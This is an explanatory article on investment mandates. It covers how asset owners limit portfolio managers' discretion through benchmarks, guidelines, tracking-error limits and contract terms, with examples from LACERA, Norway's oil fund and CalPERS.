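# Investment mandates and guidelines as limits on a portfolio manager's discretion

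## What is an investment mandate, and why do asset owners write one?

An investment mandate authorizes a firm or person to invest someone else's money. The asset owner, whose money it is, may be a pension fund, an insurer, a charitable endowment or a state fund. The manager, who chooses and trades the investments, is usually a specialist firm working for a fee. A mandate covers the objective, the standard for judging results, the fee, the reports the manager owes and how the arrangement can end. It also contains guidelines, which list the assets the manager may buy, limits on the amounts, and prohibitions. Within these terms the manager has discretion, meaning it can buy and sell without asking the asset owner.

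Asset managers worldwide ran $147 trillion in 2025, according to BCG's *2026 Global Asset Management Report* (2026). Part of that comes from individual savers, who mostly accept standard terms, but institutions have the size and advisers to negotiate. In the UK, managers ran £3.8 trillion for domestic institutional clients at the end of 2024, and 51% of it was pension money, according to The Investment Association's *UK pensions maintain leading position amid institutional market shifts* (2025). The association's longer survey, *Investment Management in the UK 2024-2025* (2025), attributes 43.1% of the institutional total to company pension schemes alone and 27.9% to insurance money.

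### The owner, the manager and the custodian

Asset owners delegate to specialist firms because these firms know more about the securities, trade more cheaply and spread the cost of research over many clients. Sometimes the law leaves owners little choice. The National Association of Pension Funds (NAPF, 2015) explains in its guide to investment management agreements that UK pension trustees, who are legally responsible for a scheme's assets, may not manage most types of investment themselves unless the financial regulator has authorised them. The law also gives trustees a reason to choose a manager carefully, because they are not liable for what the manager then does if they have satisfied themselves that it has the right knowledge and experience and complies with the investment rules.

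A third party, the custodian, holds the securities instead of the manager, processes the trades the manager orders, and reconciles its records against the manager's. This makes it much harder for a manager to steal the money or invent holdings, but it does not stop a manager from investing badly or taking risks the asset owner never wanted.

An institution can hire a manager through a separate account or a pooled fund. In a separate account, the institution keeps ownership of its assets and negotiates an investment management agreement with the manager, including guidelines written for that client. In a pooled fund, many investors combine their money and the fund appoints the manager. An investor in a pooled fund usually has to accept the terms in the prospectus or similar document, or not invest. The limits on the manager come from the fund's documents and from regulation, and no single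 investor can tighten them. NAPF describes the separate account as labour-intensive but far more flexible, and says that most of the tailoring goes into the guidelines. A small scheme may well find the pooled fund better value.

Several layers of delegation often separate a person saving for retirement from the person who invests the money. The Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central bankers, drew on interviews with more than 100 practitioners in 14 countries for *Incentive structures in institutional asset management and their implications for financial markets* (2003). It counted at least six delegated relationships in a typical defined contribution pension plan, where members bear the investment risk. These include delegation from the member to the employer, from the employer to an investment consultant and to the managers on the plan's menu, and from the management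 firm to the employee who picks the securities. A mandate binds the firm, which then has to bind its employee.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists treat this as a case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. Shah, in *The Principal–Agent Problem in Finance*, explains that the problem arises when the parties' incentives differ and the agent has information that the principal lacks. Both conditions are necessary, because an asset owner could safely leave a manager alone if their interests were identical, and could refuse to pay for bad conduct if it could see everything.

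The interests do differ, even where nobody is dishonest. Most managers charge a percentage of the assets they run, so a manager gains from attracting more money, including beyond the point where the strategy can absorb it. Time horizons differ as well. A pension fund may have to pay benefits decades from now, while its manager has its own stakeholders and internal targets. FCLTGlobal, in *Institutional Investment Mandates*, calls this a classic mismatch of horizons and regards the mandate as the asset owner's best tool for dealing with it. (FCLTGlobal is a non-profit organisation that promotes long-term investing, and asset owners and managers are both among its members.)

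The manager knows more than the asset owner about the investments and about its own ability. The owner also cannot see how hard the manager works. A month without trades may reflect careful research that found nothing worth changing, or it may reflect idleness. In one model from the literature that the Committee on the Global Financial System surveyed, managers who believe that doing nothing is best may trade anyway, because they cannot convince the client that inactivity was the right decision.

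A portfolio manager controls both the return and the risk, unlike agents in many other kinds of delegation. A sales agent who works harder sells more, but has little say over how widely the results vary. *Delegated portfolio management* (Stracca, 2005), a survey of the theory for the European Central Bank, treats this combined control as part of what distinguishes the relationship from the standard principal-agent case. *Risk taking and optimal contracts for money managers*, by Palomino and Prat, models a manager who can misbehave through the risk they take as well as by withholding effort. Studies reviewed by central bankers found that managers who were behind towards the end of an evaluation period tended to raise the risk of their portfolios, while managers who were ahead tended to lower it and lock in the gain.

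### Benchmark, active weight and tracking error

An asset owner and its manager need a benchmark to set how much risk the manager may take and to judge its performance. The benchmark is an index or reference portfolio against which they compare the manager's holdings and returns. Asset owners once left nearly everything to a single manager, including the split between shares and bonds. By 2003 many had taken back the decision on that split and were hiring specialists for narrower tasks, such as investing in domestic shares, each with a market index as its benchmark.

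A holding's active weight is its share of the portfolio minus its share of the benchmark. Suppose a manager runs £100 million of shares against an index in which an oil company makes up 5% and a bank 4%. If the manager puts £8 million into the oil company and nothing into the bank, their active weights are +3 and −4 percentage points. Owning none of the bank is therefore also an active position. If the bank's shares rise by 50% and nothing else moves, the index gains 2% and the portfolio gains nothing. Because the portfolio and the benchmark each add up to 100%, the active weights sum to zero.

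Tracking error describes the effect of such positions over time. It is the standard deviation of the difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's, or roughly the typical distance of that difference from its own average. (The formula, and the use of risk models to forecast the figure, matter once an asset owner sets a limit on it.) Five years of results for the same manager might look like this:

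| Year | Portfolio return | Benchmark return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 8% | +5 |
| 2 | −8% | −5% | −3 |
| 3 | 13% | 12% | +1 |
| 4 | 8% | 3% | +5 |
| 5 | 7% | 10% | −3 |

The manager beat the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year on average, with a tracking error of 4%. Tracking error measures how much the gap between the manager's return and the benchmark's varies, regardless of how large the gap is, so a manager that beat its benchmark by exactly 1 point every year would have a tracking error of zero. The Committee on the Global Financial System put average tracking errors for actively managed portfolios around 2003 at about 1% for bonds and between 2% and 6% for shares, so the manager in the table is typical.

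### Why results alone cannot police a manager

An asset owner might hope to skip the guidelines, watch the returns and dismiss managers who do badly. The arithmetic is against it. The usual test of whether an average differs from zero by more than luck is the t-statistic, and by convention a value of about 2 counts as good evidence. (A manager with no skill would land further than that from zero, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty.) For a manager's record, as the Australian investment newsletter Firstlinks sets out, the t-statistic is the return earned per unit of risk multiplied by the square root of time. Applied to performance against a benchmark:

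t = (average outperformance ÷ tracking error) × √years

A manager with true outperformance of 1% a year and a tracking error of 4% has a ratio of 0.25. The expected t-statistic is this ratio times the square root of the number of years, so it takes a 64-year record to reach 2. Even then, about half of such managers would fall short of 2. The five-year record in the table has a t-statistic of 0.56.

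The required time grows with the square of the tracking error. The same skill would take 16 years to show at a tracking error of 2%, and 144 years at 6%. Exceptional skill shows sooner, but not immediately. Firstlinks calculates that one year of outperformance equal to the whole tracking error, four times the ratio used here, still has a 17% chance of coming from a manager with no skill. More frequent reports do not help much. Monthly differences add up to roughly the annual one, so dividing the same period more finely adds almost no information about the average.

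Asset owners decide much faster than this. The central bankers found that clients and consultants mostly judged performance over rolling periods of three or four years, and that mandates ran for one to five years, though clients often renewed them. If yearly differences are independent and normally distributed, the good manager described above has about a one in three chance of trailing the benchmark over three years. A manager with no skill has an even chance of beating it, before fees. An asset owner who dismissed everyone behind after three years would therefore lose about a third of the good managers and keep about half of the unskilled ones.

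Emmanuel Yashchin, a statistician at IBM, and his co-authors dispute the common claim that it takes 40 years to tell whether a portfolio beats its benchmark. They used CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. In their results, CUSUM takes 40 months to detect a manager who only matches the benchmark, and less time to detect one who falls behind it. They also show that no other procedure detects underperformance as quickly for a given rate of false alarms.

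The two results are compatible because 64 years is the time needed to establish skill to a conventional standard of proof, while the CUSUM picks out managers who deserve a closer look. It raises some false alarms, but accepting them is sensible for an institution with dozens of managers and limited staff. Still, 40 months is more than three years, and a method based on returns can flag a manager only after returns have disappointed.

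Everyday risk is much easier to measure than skill. Three years of monthly figures measure a 4% tracking error to within about half a percentage point, but leave the average outperformance uncertain by more than 2 points a year either way. The risk of rare losses is harder to measure. Suppose a strategy adds 1% in most years but has a one in twenty chance each year of losing 30%. It loses money on average, but it has an 86% chance of getting through three years without a bad one. Its record would then look profitable and steady, and only someone who looked at the holdings could see the risk.

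### Pay, limits and monitoring

Asset owners therefore combine three instruments. The obvious one is pay, because giving the manager a share in the outcome brings its interests closer to the asset owner's. In practice, most institutional fees are a fixed percentage of assets, and good relative results reward the manager indirectly by attracting new clients. Some managers also earn explicit performance fees. Both kinds of reward depend on the same noisy returns, and a manager that controls its own risk can change its odds of earning them. Economists have not agreed on a best fee, and the Committee on the Global Financial System found that small changes in a model's assumptions change which fee is best in theory.

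Limits restrict the manager's decisions rather than their results. A cap on active weights, a ceiling on tracking error or a ban on borrowing applies from the first day, and compliance can be checked without a long performance record. However, limits also rule out some good investments, which is a drawback when the asset owner is paying for the manager's judgement. Limits don't make incentive pay unnecessary either. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, drop the traditional assumption that the manager chooses freely from all portfolios, and find that the best contract can combine restrictions on that choice with pay tied to a benchmark.

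Neither instrument is much use unless someone checks that the manager follows it. Monitoring includes the manager's reports, the custodian's separate record of the holdings, and the asset owner's periodic reviews of the manager's people and process. The International Social Security Association (ISSA), in *Guideline 22. Manager monitoring and evaluation*, advises social security funds to write clear and observable guidelines and benchmarks, and to have a committee or an outside party such as the custodian watch for breaches. Being observable matters most, because a custodian can test a portfolio against "no more than 5% in any one company" but not against "invest prudently", though that may be a sound instruction.

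## What does a mandate say?

Most clauses in a mandate are hard limits, targets or standards of judgement. A hard limit is one that the manager may not breach with its own trades, such as a 5% cap on holdings in any one company. A target is a position or result to aim for, and a manager that misses it must explain why but has not broken the contract. A standard of judgement describes how the manager should decide, for example prudently. The asset owner can apply it only by examining how the manager reached a decision.

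All three appear in LACERA's *Investment Management Agreement* (2022), the template that the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association, a public pension fund, drew up for hiring outside managers. It runs to 33 pages before the exhibits, and much of it covers insurance, confidentiality, record-keeping and other matters that have little to do with choosing investments.

Some asset owners have to start from the manager's draft. The UK industry has a standard form, but NAPF reports that managers prefer their in-house versions, which often favour the manager. It advises trustees to compare these drafts before choosing a firm, because they have less bargaining power afterwards.

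### Appointment and standard of care

LACERA appoints the manager as a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to act in the client's interest, and gives it authority over a defined pool of assets. LACERA can add or withdraw money at any time. The manager may not vote the shares without LACERA's consent. UK trustees often let the manager vote under its own policy, although they can impose theirs.

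The manager also needs to know whose instructions to follow. LACERA supplies a list of authorised people with specimen signatures. Their written instructions bind the manager on receipt, and can include an order to stop trading. If anyone else sends an instruction, the manager must refuse it and tell LACERA's chief investment officer in writing.

The main test of a manager's conduct is the standard of care. LACERA holds the manager to the skill and diligence of a prudent person who acts in a similar capacity and is "familiar with these matters", so the manager is compared with another professional. Prudence is judged by the decision rather than its result, so a prudent manager can still lose money.

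Liability clauses determine who pays when something goes wrong. A typical UK manager accepts liability for negligence, wilful default and fraud, and often for breach of contract too. Liability for breach is important for hard limits because a manager who buys a forbidden bond carefully and in good faith has plainly broken the agreement, even though the trustees could struggle to prove negligence. LACERA goes further and makes the manager cover claims arising from "any investment decision", which is broad enough to include decisions made without fault.

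Asset owners also differ on whether a sales pitch binds the manager. NAPF warns that under the usual UK wording, nothing a manager said during selection is binding unless the contract repeats it. LACERA makes the manager's proposal, including oral statements, part of the agreement, though the proposal ranks last if the documents conflict.

### Objective and benchmark

The objective is often the vaguest part of a mandate. LACERA's manager must use its "best efforts" to increase the value of the assets within the guidelines, a requirement that could apply to almost any manager. The benchmark makes the objective more precise, because the manager must report its results against an index and a group of similar managers every quarter.

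Some asset owners set explicit targets. In its pension investment policy, the City of Alexandria (2024) expects active managers to beat their benchmark over a market cycle after fees and to rank in the upper half of managers with a similar style. Managers of index portfolios must nearly match their benchmark each quarter before fees.

The index manager's target is easy to apply, since a large gap in a single quarter means something has gone wrong. The active manager's target is much harder to apply because a market cycle has no fixed length, so a manager that is behind can argue that the cycle has not finished. Ranking in the lower half of a group does not necessarily show failure either, since half the group has to rank there and luck decides much of the order over a few years. An active manager can learn from the targets what the client wants, but the client can rarely use them to establish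 whether the manager has failed.

### Guidelines: permitted assets, caps and quality limits

The guidelines are usually in a schedule at the back of the agreement, and the asset owner's investment consultant negotiates them. LACERA's template leaves the numbers blank because they depend on the strategy.

Guidelines normally begin with the assets the manager may hold. An instrument invented after they are written is excluded if they list permitted assets, but allowed if they list only prohibited ones.

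Caps on single companies and sectors limit how much one mistake can cost. A cap can apply to the holding itself or to its active weight. If a company makes up 7% of the benchmark, a flat 5% cap forces the manager to hold at least 2 percentage points less than the benchmark, whatever it thinks of the company. A cap of 2 points on the active weight would let it hold anything from 5% to 9%.

Price changes can also push a holding over its cap. Suppose a manager with a £100 million portfolio and a 5% cap holds £4.8 million of one company. If those shares rise by 10% and no other prices change, the holding reaches 5.25% of the portfolio. This is a passive breach, because the manager did not trade. Buying shares to reach 5.25% would have been an active breach. NAPF notes that market movements alone do not usually put a manager in breach of contract, and tells trustees to decide in advance whether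 the manager must bring the portfolio back within the limit as soon as possible or may choose when to do so.

Bond guidelines add limits on credit quality and duration. Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. A portfolio with a duration of six years loses roughly 6% if rates rise by one percentage point. In the *Statement of Investment Objectives and Policies* (2020) of BCERS, a US retirement system, the average rating of a manager's core bond portfolio must be AA or higher "under all circumstances", while its average duration "should" be within one year of the benchmark's. The wording suggests that the rating is a hard limit and the duration range is a target. If the benchmark's duration is six years, a manager who keeps the portfolio's duration between five and seven years will have a return within about one percentage point of the benchmark's after a one-point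 rise in all rates.

A minimum average credit rating can allow a manager to hold bonds rated well below that minimum. Rating scales run in steps from AAA through AA+, AA and so on down to BBB and below. If the custodian counts each step equally, a portfolio with three quarters in AAA bonds and one quarter in BBB bonds, six steps below AA, averages AA. An asset owner that wants to keep out BBB bonds has to exclude them separately in the mandate.

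Borrowing and derivatives need their own clauses because they can raise risk without appearing as large holdings. A manager with £100 million in shares could buy futures contracts on another £10 million of shares for a small deposit. The portfolio would gain or lose as if it held £110 million, although its list of shares had barely changed. A limit therefore has to be based on the exposure a contract creates, not what the manager paid for it. UK trustees also have to check the scheme's rules, which may prohibit lending out securities or restrict borrowing.

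Guidelines for active managers may also include a range for tracking error. The upper limit restricts how far returns can stray from the benchmark, and the lower limit discourages closet indexing, where a manager charges for active management but holds a portfolio close to the index.

Ethical restrictions can be much weaker than they look. LACERA asks managers not to buy tobacco companies, but only when another security offers the same risk, return and diversification. Otherwise the manager should choose whatever it expects to add the most value, and list any tobacco holding in a monthly certificate. Similar terms cover companies that do business in Sudan or in Iran's energy sector. Two securities are hardly ever identical, so the manager still makes almost the whole decision, and the main practical effect is that LACERA learns about these holdings.

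LACERA can change the guidelines on its own by written notice, but most other amendments need both parties' signatures. NAPF recommends a similar procedure. A manager that dislikes the new guidelines can resign.

### Trading, fees and reports

The manager chooses the brokers and must seek the most favourable overall price and execution, not just the lowest commission. This is another standard of judgement, but LACERA adds hard limits where the manager's own interests are involved. The manager may not send orders to an affiliated broker, and it may not buy from or sell to the account itself unless LACERA approves each trade in writing.

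The fee schedule attached to the template is for a cash portfolio run by J.P. Morgan, which charges 0.10% a year on a small account and 0.05% on one above $1 billion. The lower rate applies to the whole account, not just the part above the threshold. In LACERA's worked example, the annual fee on an average balance of $1.151 billion is $575,500. At $999 million, where the rate is 0.06%, the manager would earn $599,400. The manager therefore loses income when the account grows just past a threshold, which reverses the usual incentive to gather assets. LACERA also gets any better fee the manager offers another client.

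Every month the manager reports its trades, holdings, performance and commissions, and reconciles the account with the custodian. An officer of the firm must certify that the reports are accurate and consistent with the guidelines. The manager has three business days to disclose a change in its senior staff or a change of more than 5% in its ownership, and 30 days to report that it has won or lost another client. These duties give LACERA early signs of trouble that returns would be slow to show. It can also inspect the manager's records for up to seven years after the contract ends. (How much of this checking a computer can do is a matter for the section on compliance.)

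### Breach and termination

LACERA's contract lasts for twelve months and renews automatically, but LACERA can end it at any time, without giving a reason, on one day's notice. The manager must give 90 days' notice. NAPF similarly advises UK trustees to seek an immediate right to leave and at least three months' notice from the manager, because they would need time to find a replacement.

If the manager materially fails to perform, it has 30 days after written notice to correct the failure. It gets no such period if it fails repeatedly, becomes insolvent or comes under investigation for fraud. LACERA could dismiss the manager the next day anyway, so the 30 days mainly protect it financially, because a manager dismissed for default loses its unpaid fees and owes damages.

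The clauses leave very different amounts to the manager:

| Clause | Kind | What the manager still decides |
|---|---|---|
| No trading with the account as principal without approval (LACERA) | Hard limit | Only whether to ask |
| Average credit rating of AA or higher (BCERS) | Hard limit | Which bonds make up the average |
| Duration within one year of the benchmark (BCERS) | Target | Where to sit in the range, and perhaps when to leave it |
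| Beat the benchmark over a market cycle (City of Alexandria) | Target | Everything the guidelines allow |
| Avoid tobacco if an equivalent exists (LACERA) | Standard of judgement | Whether an equivalent exists |
| Act as a prudent professional would (LACERA) | Standard of judgement | The decision itself, subject to later review |

Hard limits are the easiest to enforce, but they cover only what the drafter foresaw. The standard of care applies to everything else, including a portfolio that meets every limit and is still reckless. An asset owner that relied on the standard of care alone would usually learn of a problem only after a loss, and might then have to prove its case in court.

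### Norway's oil fund

The same drafting problem arises when a government or board delegates the management of an entire, very large fund. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's petroleum revenue. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025), parliament endorses the decisions that matter most for risk and return, while operational decisions are made close to the markets. The ministry writes the mandate for the central bank, Norges Bank, whose investment arm runs the fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment Mandate Government Pension Fund Global* then delegates management to that arm's chief executive and adds further risk limits. If the two mandates conflict, the ministry's prevails.

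The objective in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. That could justify almost any portfolio, so it is mainly the benchmark and the risk limit that constrain the manager. The benchmark is 70% shares and 30% bonds. The main limit is 125 basis points (1.25 percentage points) of expected relative volatility, also called forecast tracking error. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management* explains that, at this level, the fund's return is expected to differ from the benchmark's by more than 1.25 points in only one year out of three. The manager forecasts the figure from past price movements and warns that no single measure can capture the fund's risks.

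The limit has changed with experience and politics. It was 150 basis points from 1998 and fell to 100 after the financial crisis. Norges Bank's *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global* argued for 200, on the grounds that this would let the bank exploit the fund's particular strengths. The ministry raised the limit to 125 in 2016, and it was still 125 nine years later, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. In the terms for a review of the fund's active management, the ministry noted that property and unlisted infrastructure had contributed most to recent deviations from the benchmark. A limit meant for picking shares and bonds therefore also restricts how far the fund can move into assets outside its index.

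IPE reported that an official committee chaired by the Norwegian professor Ulf Sverdrup wanted to loosen the mandate further. The committee told the ministry that a more dangerous world called for more flexibility, and proposed a more general mandate based on principles. In the terms used here, it wanted to replace some hard limits with standards of judgement. That would help a manager respond to events nobody foresaw, but it would make it harder for parliament to tell whether the manager had followed instructions.

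### CalPERS's total portfolio approach

CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, has moved in a similar direction with a much larger risk limit. It had $635.4 billion in June 2026. Its board used to set a target and a permitted range for each asset class, with separate limits on matters such as tracking error, duration and credit quality. In November 2025 the board adopted a total portfolio approach, under which staff judge each investment by what it adds to the whole fund. The investment committee voted 10–0 for the change, according to CalPERS (2025), and the chair asked for a governance review within two years of it. CalPERS's *Investment Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2026) record an 11–0 vote for the detailed policy in June 2026.

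CalPERS's *Public Employees’ Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, compares the fund with a reference portfolio of 75% global shares and 25% US Treasury bonds, and limits active risk to 400 basis points. Active risk is a forecast of how far the fund's return could differ from the reference portfolio's, like Norway's expected relative volatility. If active risk were at the limit and results were normally distributed, the two returns would differ by more than 4 percentage points, or about $25 billion on CalPERS's assets, in about one year out of three.

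The limit is more than three times Norway's, largely because CalPERS has more than a third of its money in private assets and the reference portfolio has none. Staff can now use all 400 basis points wherever they see the best opportunities, instead of working within a separate allowance for each asset class. The new policy did not obviously increase the total risk they can take, since Deming (2026), in *Total Fund Policy Review*, told the committee that the old limits had together allowed about 450 basis points.

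Other hard limits remain. Total leverage may not exceed 20% of the fund's net value, although borrowing inside private funds counts only if CalPERS is directly liable for it. Staff may not use derivatives to get around policy limits. The chief investment officer needs the committee's approval to commit more than $3 billion to a single private equity fund.

The main limit is less strict than its wording suggests. If active risk exceeds 400 basis points, staff must notify the committee, explain the cause and discuss what to do. CalPERS sets no deadline for bringing it down because calculated active risk can jump without a trade. Private assets are revalued late, so when share prices fall sharply, the private holdings temporarily look like a larger part of the fund. Selling them in a hurry to fix this kind of passive breach could cost more than waiting.

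A more serious difficulty is that whether a fund is within its risk limit can depend on the model used to measure the risk. In its *Trust Level Review* (2026), CalPERS put active risk at 235 basis points on 30 June 2026, below the 250 to 350 at which staff expect to operate. For the same date, Wilshire, which advises the CalPERS board, estimated relative risk at 4.57% in its *California Public Employees Retirement System Performance Review* (2026). Wilshire's figure is almost twice as high even though it covers only differences in asset allocation, not the choice of individual investments. The policy relies on CalPERS's own model, so the fund was within its limit, but it would have exceeded the limit on Wilshire's assumptions.

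Neither estimate is necessarily wrong, because the risk of assets that rarely trade depends heavily on how a model treats them. Whoever chooses the model therefore partly decides how strict the limit is. CalPERS acknowledges that calculated risk can change when the assumptions do, and has a consultant oversee the method. A range for each asset class is cruder and misses some opportunities, but anyone with a list of holdings and their values can check whether the portfolio is within it.

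### Limits that come from law

Some limits apply whatever the parties write. In the US, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans. It requires fiduciaries to follow the plan's governing documents as far as those documents are consistent with the Act. The Department of Labor counts a written investment policy among these documents, so a manager who ignores the guidelines can break the law as well as the contract. A manager also cannot defend an imprudent investment by pointing out that the guidelines called for it. ERISA does not cover public funds such as LACERA, which takes its standard of care from California law.

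The Pensions Act 1995 and its regulations require UK pension managers to diversify and to invest mainly on regulated markets. NAPF adds that a manager who tries to cap its liability, for example at a multiple of its fees, may breach the same Act.

Investors in pooled funds cannot negotiate the mandate, and the law protects them more. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a US mutual fund must state its policy on matters such as borrowing, lending and concentrating in one industry. These policies are called fundamental, and changing them requires a shareholder vote. Under a separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a fund whose name suggests a type of investment, such as bonds or Japanese shares, must normally keep at least 80% of its assets in that type. In 2023 the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest characteristics such as "growth" or "sustainable". In March 2025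 it postponed compliance to June 2026 for larger fund groups and December 2026 for smaller ones.

European retail funds known as UCITS may ordinarily put no more than 5% of their assets in the securities of one issuer. National regulators can raise this limit to 10%, provided that holdings above 5% total no more than 40% of the fund. The most concentrated portfolio this allows has four holdings of 10% and twelve of 5%, so a fully invested fund needs at least 16 issuers. Government bonds and index funds have looser limits. If a fund exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control, the manager must make correcting it a priority when selling, with due regard to investors' interests. NAPF asks trustees to consider the same compromise for passive breaches.

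### Should mandates be longer-term?

FCLTGlobal wants asset owners to write longer horizons into their contracts. LACERA's template, by contrast, gives the manager a one-year contract, requires monthly reports and lets LACERA dismiss the manager with little or no notice. A manager on these terms has good reason to avoid an investment that will look bad for two years before it pays off. A longer-term contract could emphasize five-year results over the latest quarter in reports, base fees on several years of performance, or commit the client for longer.

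The evidence on short records supports part of this case. The good manager from the earlier example has about a one in three chance of trailing the benchmark over three years and about a one in five chance over ten, so a longer evaluation period would spare some good managers. But a manager with no skill would still have an even chance of being ahead before fees after ten years, and the client would have paid fees for much longer.

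Long commitments are also risky because an asset owner may need to leave at once if key staff resign or the manager starts breaching its limits, and waiting does not fix either problem. Managers also benefit from contracts that are harder to end, so when an organisation with managers among its members recommends longer terms, the advice may reflect their interests.

LACERA can get much of the benefit without giving up the right to leave. Its agreement can renew year after year, and although it can dismiss a manager immediately, it does not have to do so after a bad quarter. The manager fears how the client will judge its results, so a written commitment to evaluate performance over five or more years, with immediate termination reserved for breaches and changes of staff, would probably do more than a long notice period.

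## What does a tracking-error limit permit and forbid?

A tracking-error limit can replace a long list of caps on companies, sectors and countries, because it combines every difference between the portfolio and the benchmark into a single figure. Norway and CalPERS both use one as their main limit. But such a limit permits some portfolios that are much riskier than the benchmark and forbids some that are safer.

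The size of the limit depends on how much the asset owner wants to delegate. Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, put typical limits at 0.5% to 1.5% within each asset class where the board fixes the class weights. Boards that take a total portfolio approach allow perhaps 3% to 5% for the whole fund. A limit of zero would be impractical even for an index fund. The Norwegian government's *Main aspects of the management of the Government Pension Fund* explains that the benchmark changes constantly, that some of its securities are hard to obtain, and that a manager has to weigh trading costs against how closely the fund matches the benchmark.

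### The formula

Each asset contributes its active weight times its return to the gap between the portfolio and the benchmark. To forecast how much that gap will vary, a manager needs the active weights and an estimate of how the assets' returns vary, separately and together. In the notation of *Robust Asset Allocation for Robo-Advisors* (2019):

TE = √[(x − b)ᵀ Σ (x − b)]

Here x is the list of portfolio weights and b the list of benchmark weights, so x − b is the list of active weights. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for every asset. Its diagonal contains each asset's variance, which is its volatility squared, and the other cells contain the covariances, which measure how far two assets move together. The multiplication takes every pair of assets, multiplies their two active weights by their covariance, and adds up the results. (The raised T only turns a column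 of numbers into a row so that this works.) The sum is a variance, and its square root is the tracking error. For two assets with active weights a₁ and a₂, volatilities σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, it comes to:

TE² = a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + 2a₁a₂ρσ₁σ₂

Suppose the two assets are uncorrelated, the first has a volatility of 20% and the second 10%, and the benchmark is split equally between them. A manager who moves ten percentage points of the portfolio from the second asset to the first has active weights of +0.1 and −0.1. The tracking error is √(0.1² × 0.2² + 0.1² × 0.1²), or 2.24%. Moving ten points the other way reverses both signs and gives the same tracking error.

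| Portfolio | Tracking error | Total volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 (benchmark) | 0 | 11.2% |
| 60/40 | 2.24% | 12.6% |
| 40/60 | 2.24% | 10.0% |

A manager who adds risk relative to the benchmark can use the same amount of a tracking-error limit as one who reduces it. An asset owner that cares about total losses therefore has to control them through the choice of benchmark or a second limit.

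Tracking error depends on the correlation between assets as well as the size of the positions. If the two assets had a correlation of 0.8, the same ten-point shift would give a tracking error of only 1.34%. A manager can therefore make large shifts between assets that usually move together, such as the shares of two oil companies, and stay within the limit as long as they keep doing so.

If both volatilities double, the tracking error of the ten-point position doubles to 4.47%, even if the manager makes no trades. Under a 3% limit, the manager could at first move up to 13.4 points away from the benchmark, but can now move only 6.7. The ten-point position was within the limit and is now a passive breach (see the section on compliance). When markets are calm, the permitted positions grow again, so a manager who always uses the whole limit will hold its largest positions just before volatility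 rises.

The CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment analysts, summarised an experiment that isolates this effect. The researcher assigned stocks worth at least $2 billion alternately to a portfolio and a target, 449 to each, and never changed the holdings. Two risk models then produced a new forecast of tracking error every quarter. According to the summary, a limit on such a forecast could make a manager trade just because recent markets had changed the estimate.

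### Why the best portfolio under the limit can be inefficient

A manager whose client rewards outperformance and limits tracking error has a clear optimisation problem: find the active weights with the highest expected return for a given tracking error. Richard Roll solved it in 1992. The best active weights depend on the expected returns and covariances of the assets, but not on the benchmark. The manager makes the same changes to a good benchmark as to a bad one, and so carries over any inefficiency in it. (A portfolio is inefficient if another one offers the same expected return with less total risk.)

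Suppose shares have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, two bond funds each have an expected return of 4% and a volatility of 10%, and all three assets are uncorrelated. The benchmark is badly diversified because it puts 45% in the first bond fund and only 5% in the second.

| Portfolio | Shares / bonds 1 / bonds 2 | Expected return | Total volatility | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
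| Benchmark | 50 / 45 / 5 | 6.0% | 11.0% | 0 |
| Benchmark with its bonds split evenly | 50 / 25 / 25 | 6.0% | 10.6% | 2.83% |
| Manager's best portfolio at 2.12% tracking error | 60 / 40 / 0 | 6.4% | 12.6% | 2.12% |
| Least risky portfolio with the same return | 60 / 20 / 20 | 6.4% | 12.3% | 3.54% |

Splitting the bonds evenly would reduce total risk without lowering expected return. But the manager has no reason to do it, because it adds nothing to expected outperformance and produces a tracking error of 2.83%, which a limit of 2.12% would forbid. Instead, the manager buys shares and sells equal amounts of both bond funds, which leaves the portfolio with none of the bond fund that the benchmark should have held more of.

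The manager's portfolio also has a beta of about 1.15, so it tends to move 1.15% when the benchmark moves 1%. Roll's solution gives a beta above 1 whenever the benchmark has a higher expected return than the least risky portfolio available, as it normally does. *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints* recounts that Roll suggested a separate constraint on beta.

Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, described all the portfolios open to such a manager. On a chart of expected return against total variance, the portfolios with a given tracking error form an ellipse. A manager who ignores total risk chooses the portfolio at the top, where expected return is highest. The ellipse is fairly flat there, so moving a little way towards lower risk lowers expected return only slightly. Jorion therefore proposed capping total volatility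 as well as tracking error.

Suppose the client in the example also caps total volatility at 12.0%. The manager would then hold about 58% in shares, 31% in the first bond fund and 11% in the second. Expected outperformance would fall from 0.40 to 0.31 percentage points, and the portfolio's volatility would exceed the benchmark's by 1.0 point instead of 1.7. If the cap were set at the benchmark's own volatility, expected outperformance would be only 0.08 points, because in this example all the extra return comes from the riskiest asset.

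The geometry holds generally, but the size of the gain depends on the inputs. *Improved Tracking-Error Management for Active and Passive Investing* (De Nard, Ledoit and Wolf, 2025) points out that Jorion used only five assets and chose the expected returns to suit the model. Others have since paired tracking error with different measures of total risk. *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management* (Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues, 2024) uses value-at-risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a small probability. It calculates the lowest value-at-risk attainable at each level of tracking error, which would let an asset owner check whether a manager can meet both limits at once.

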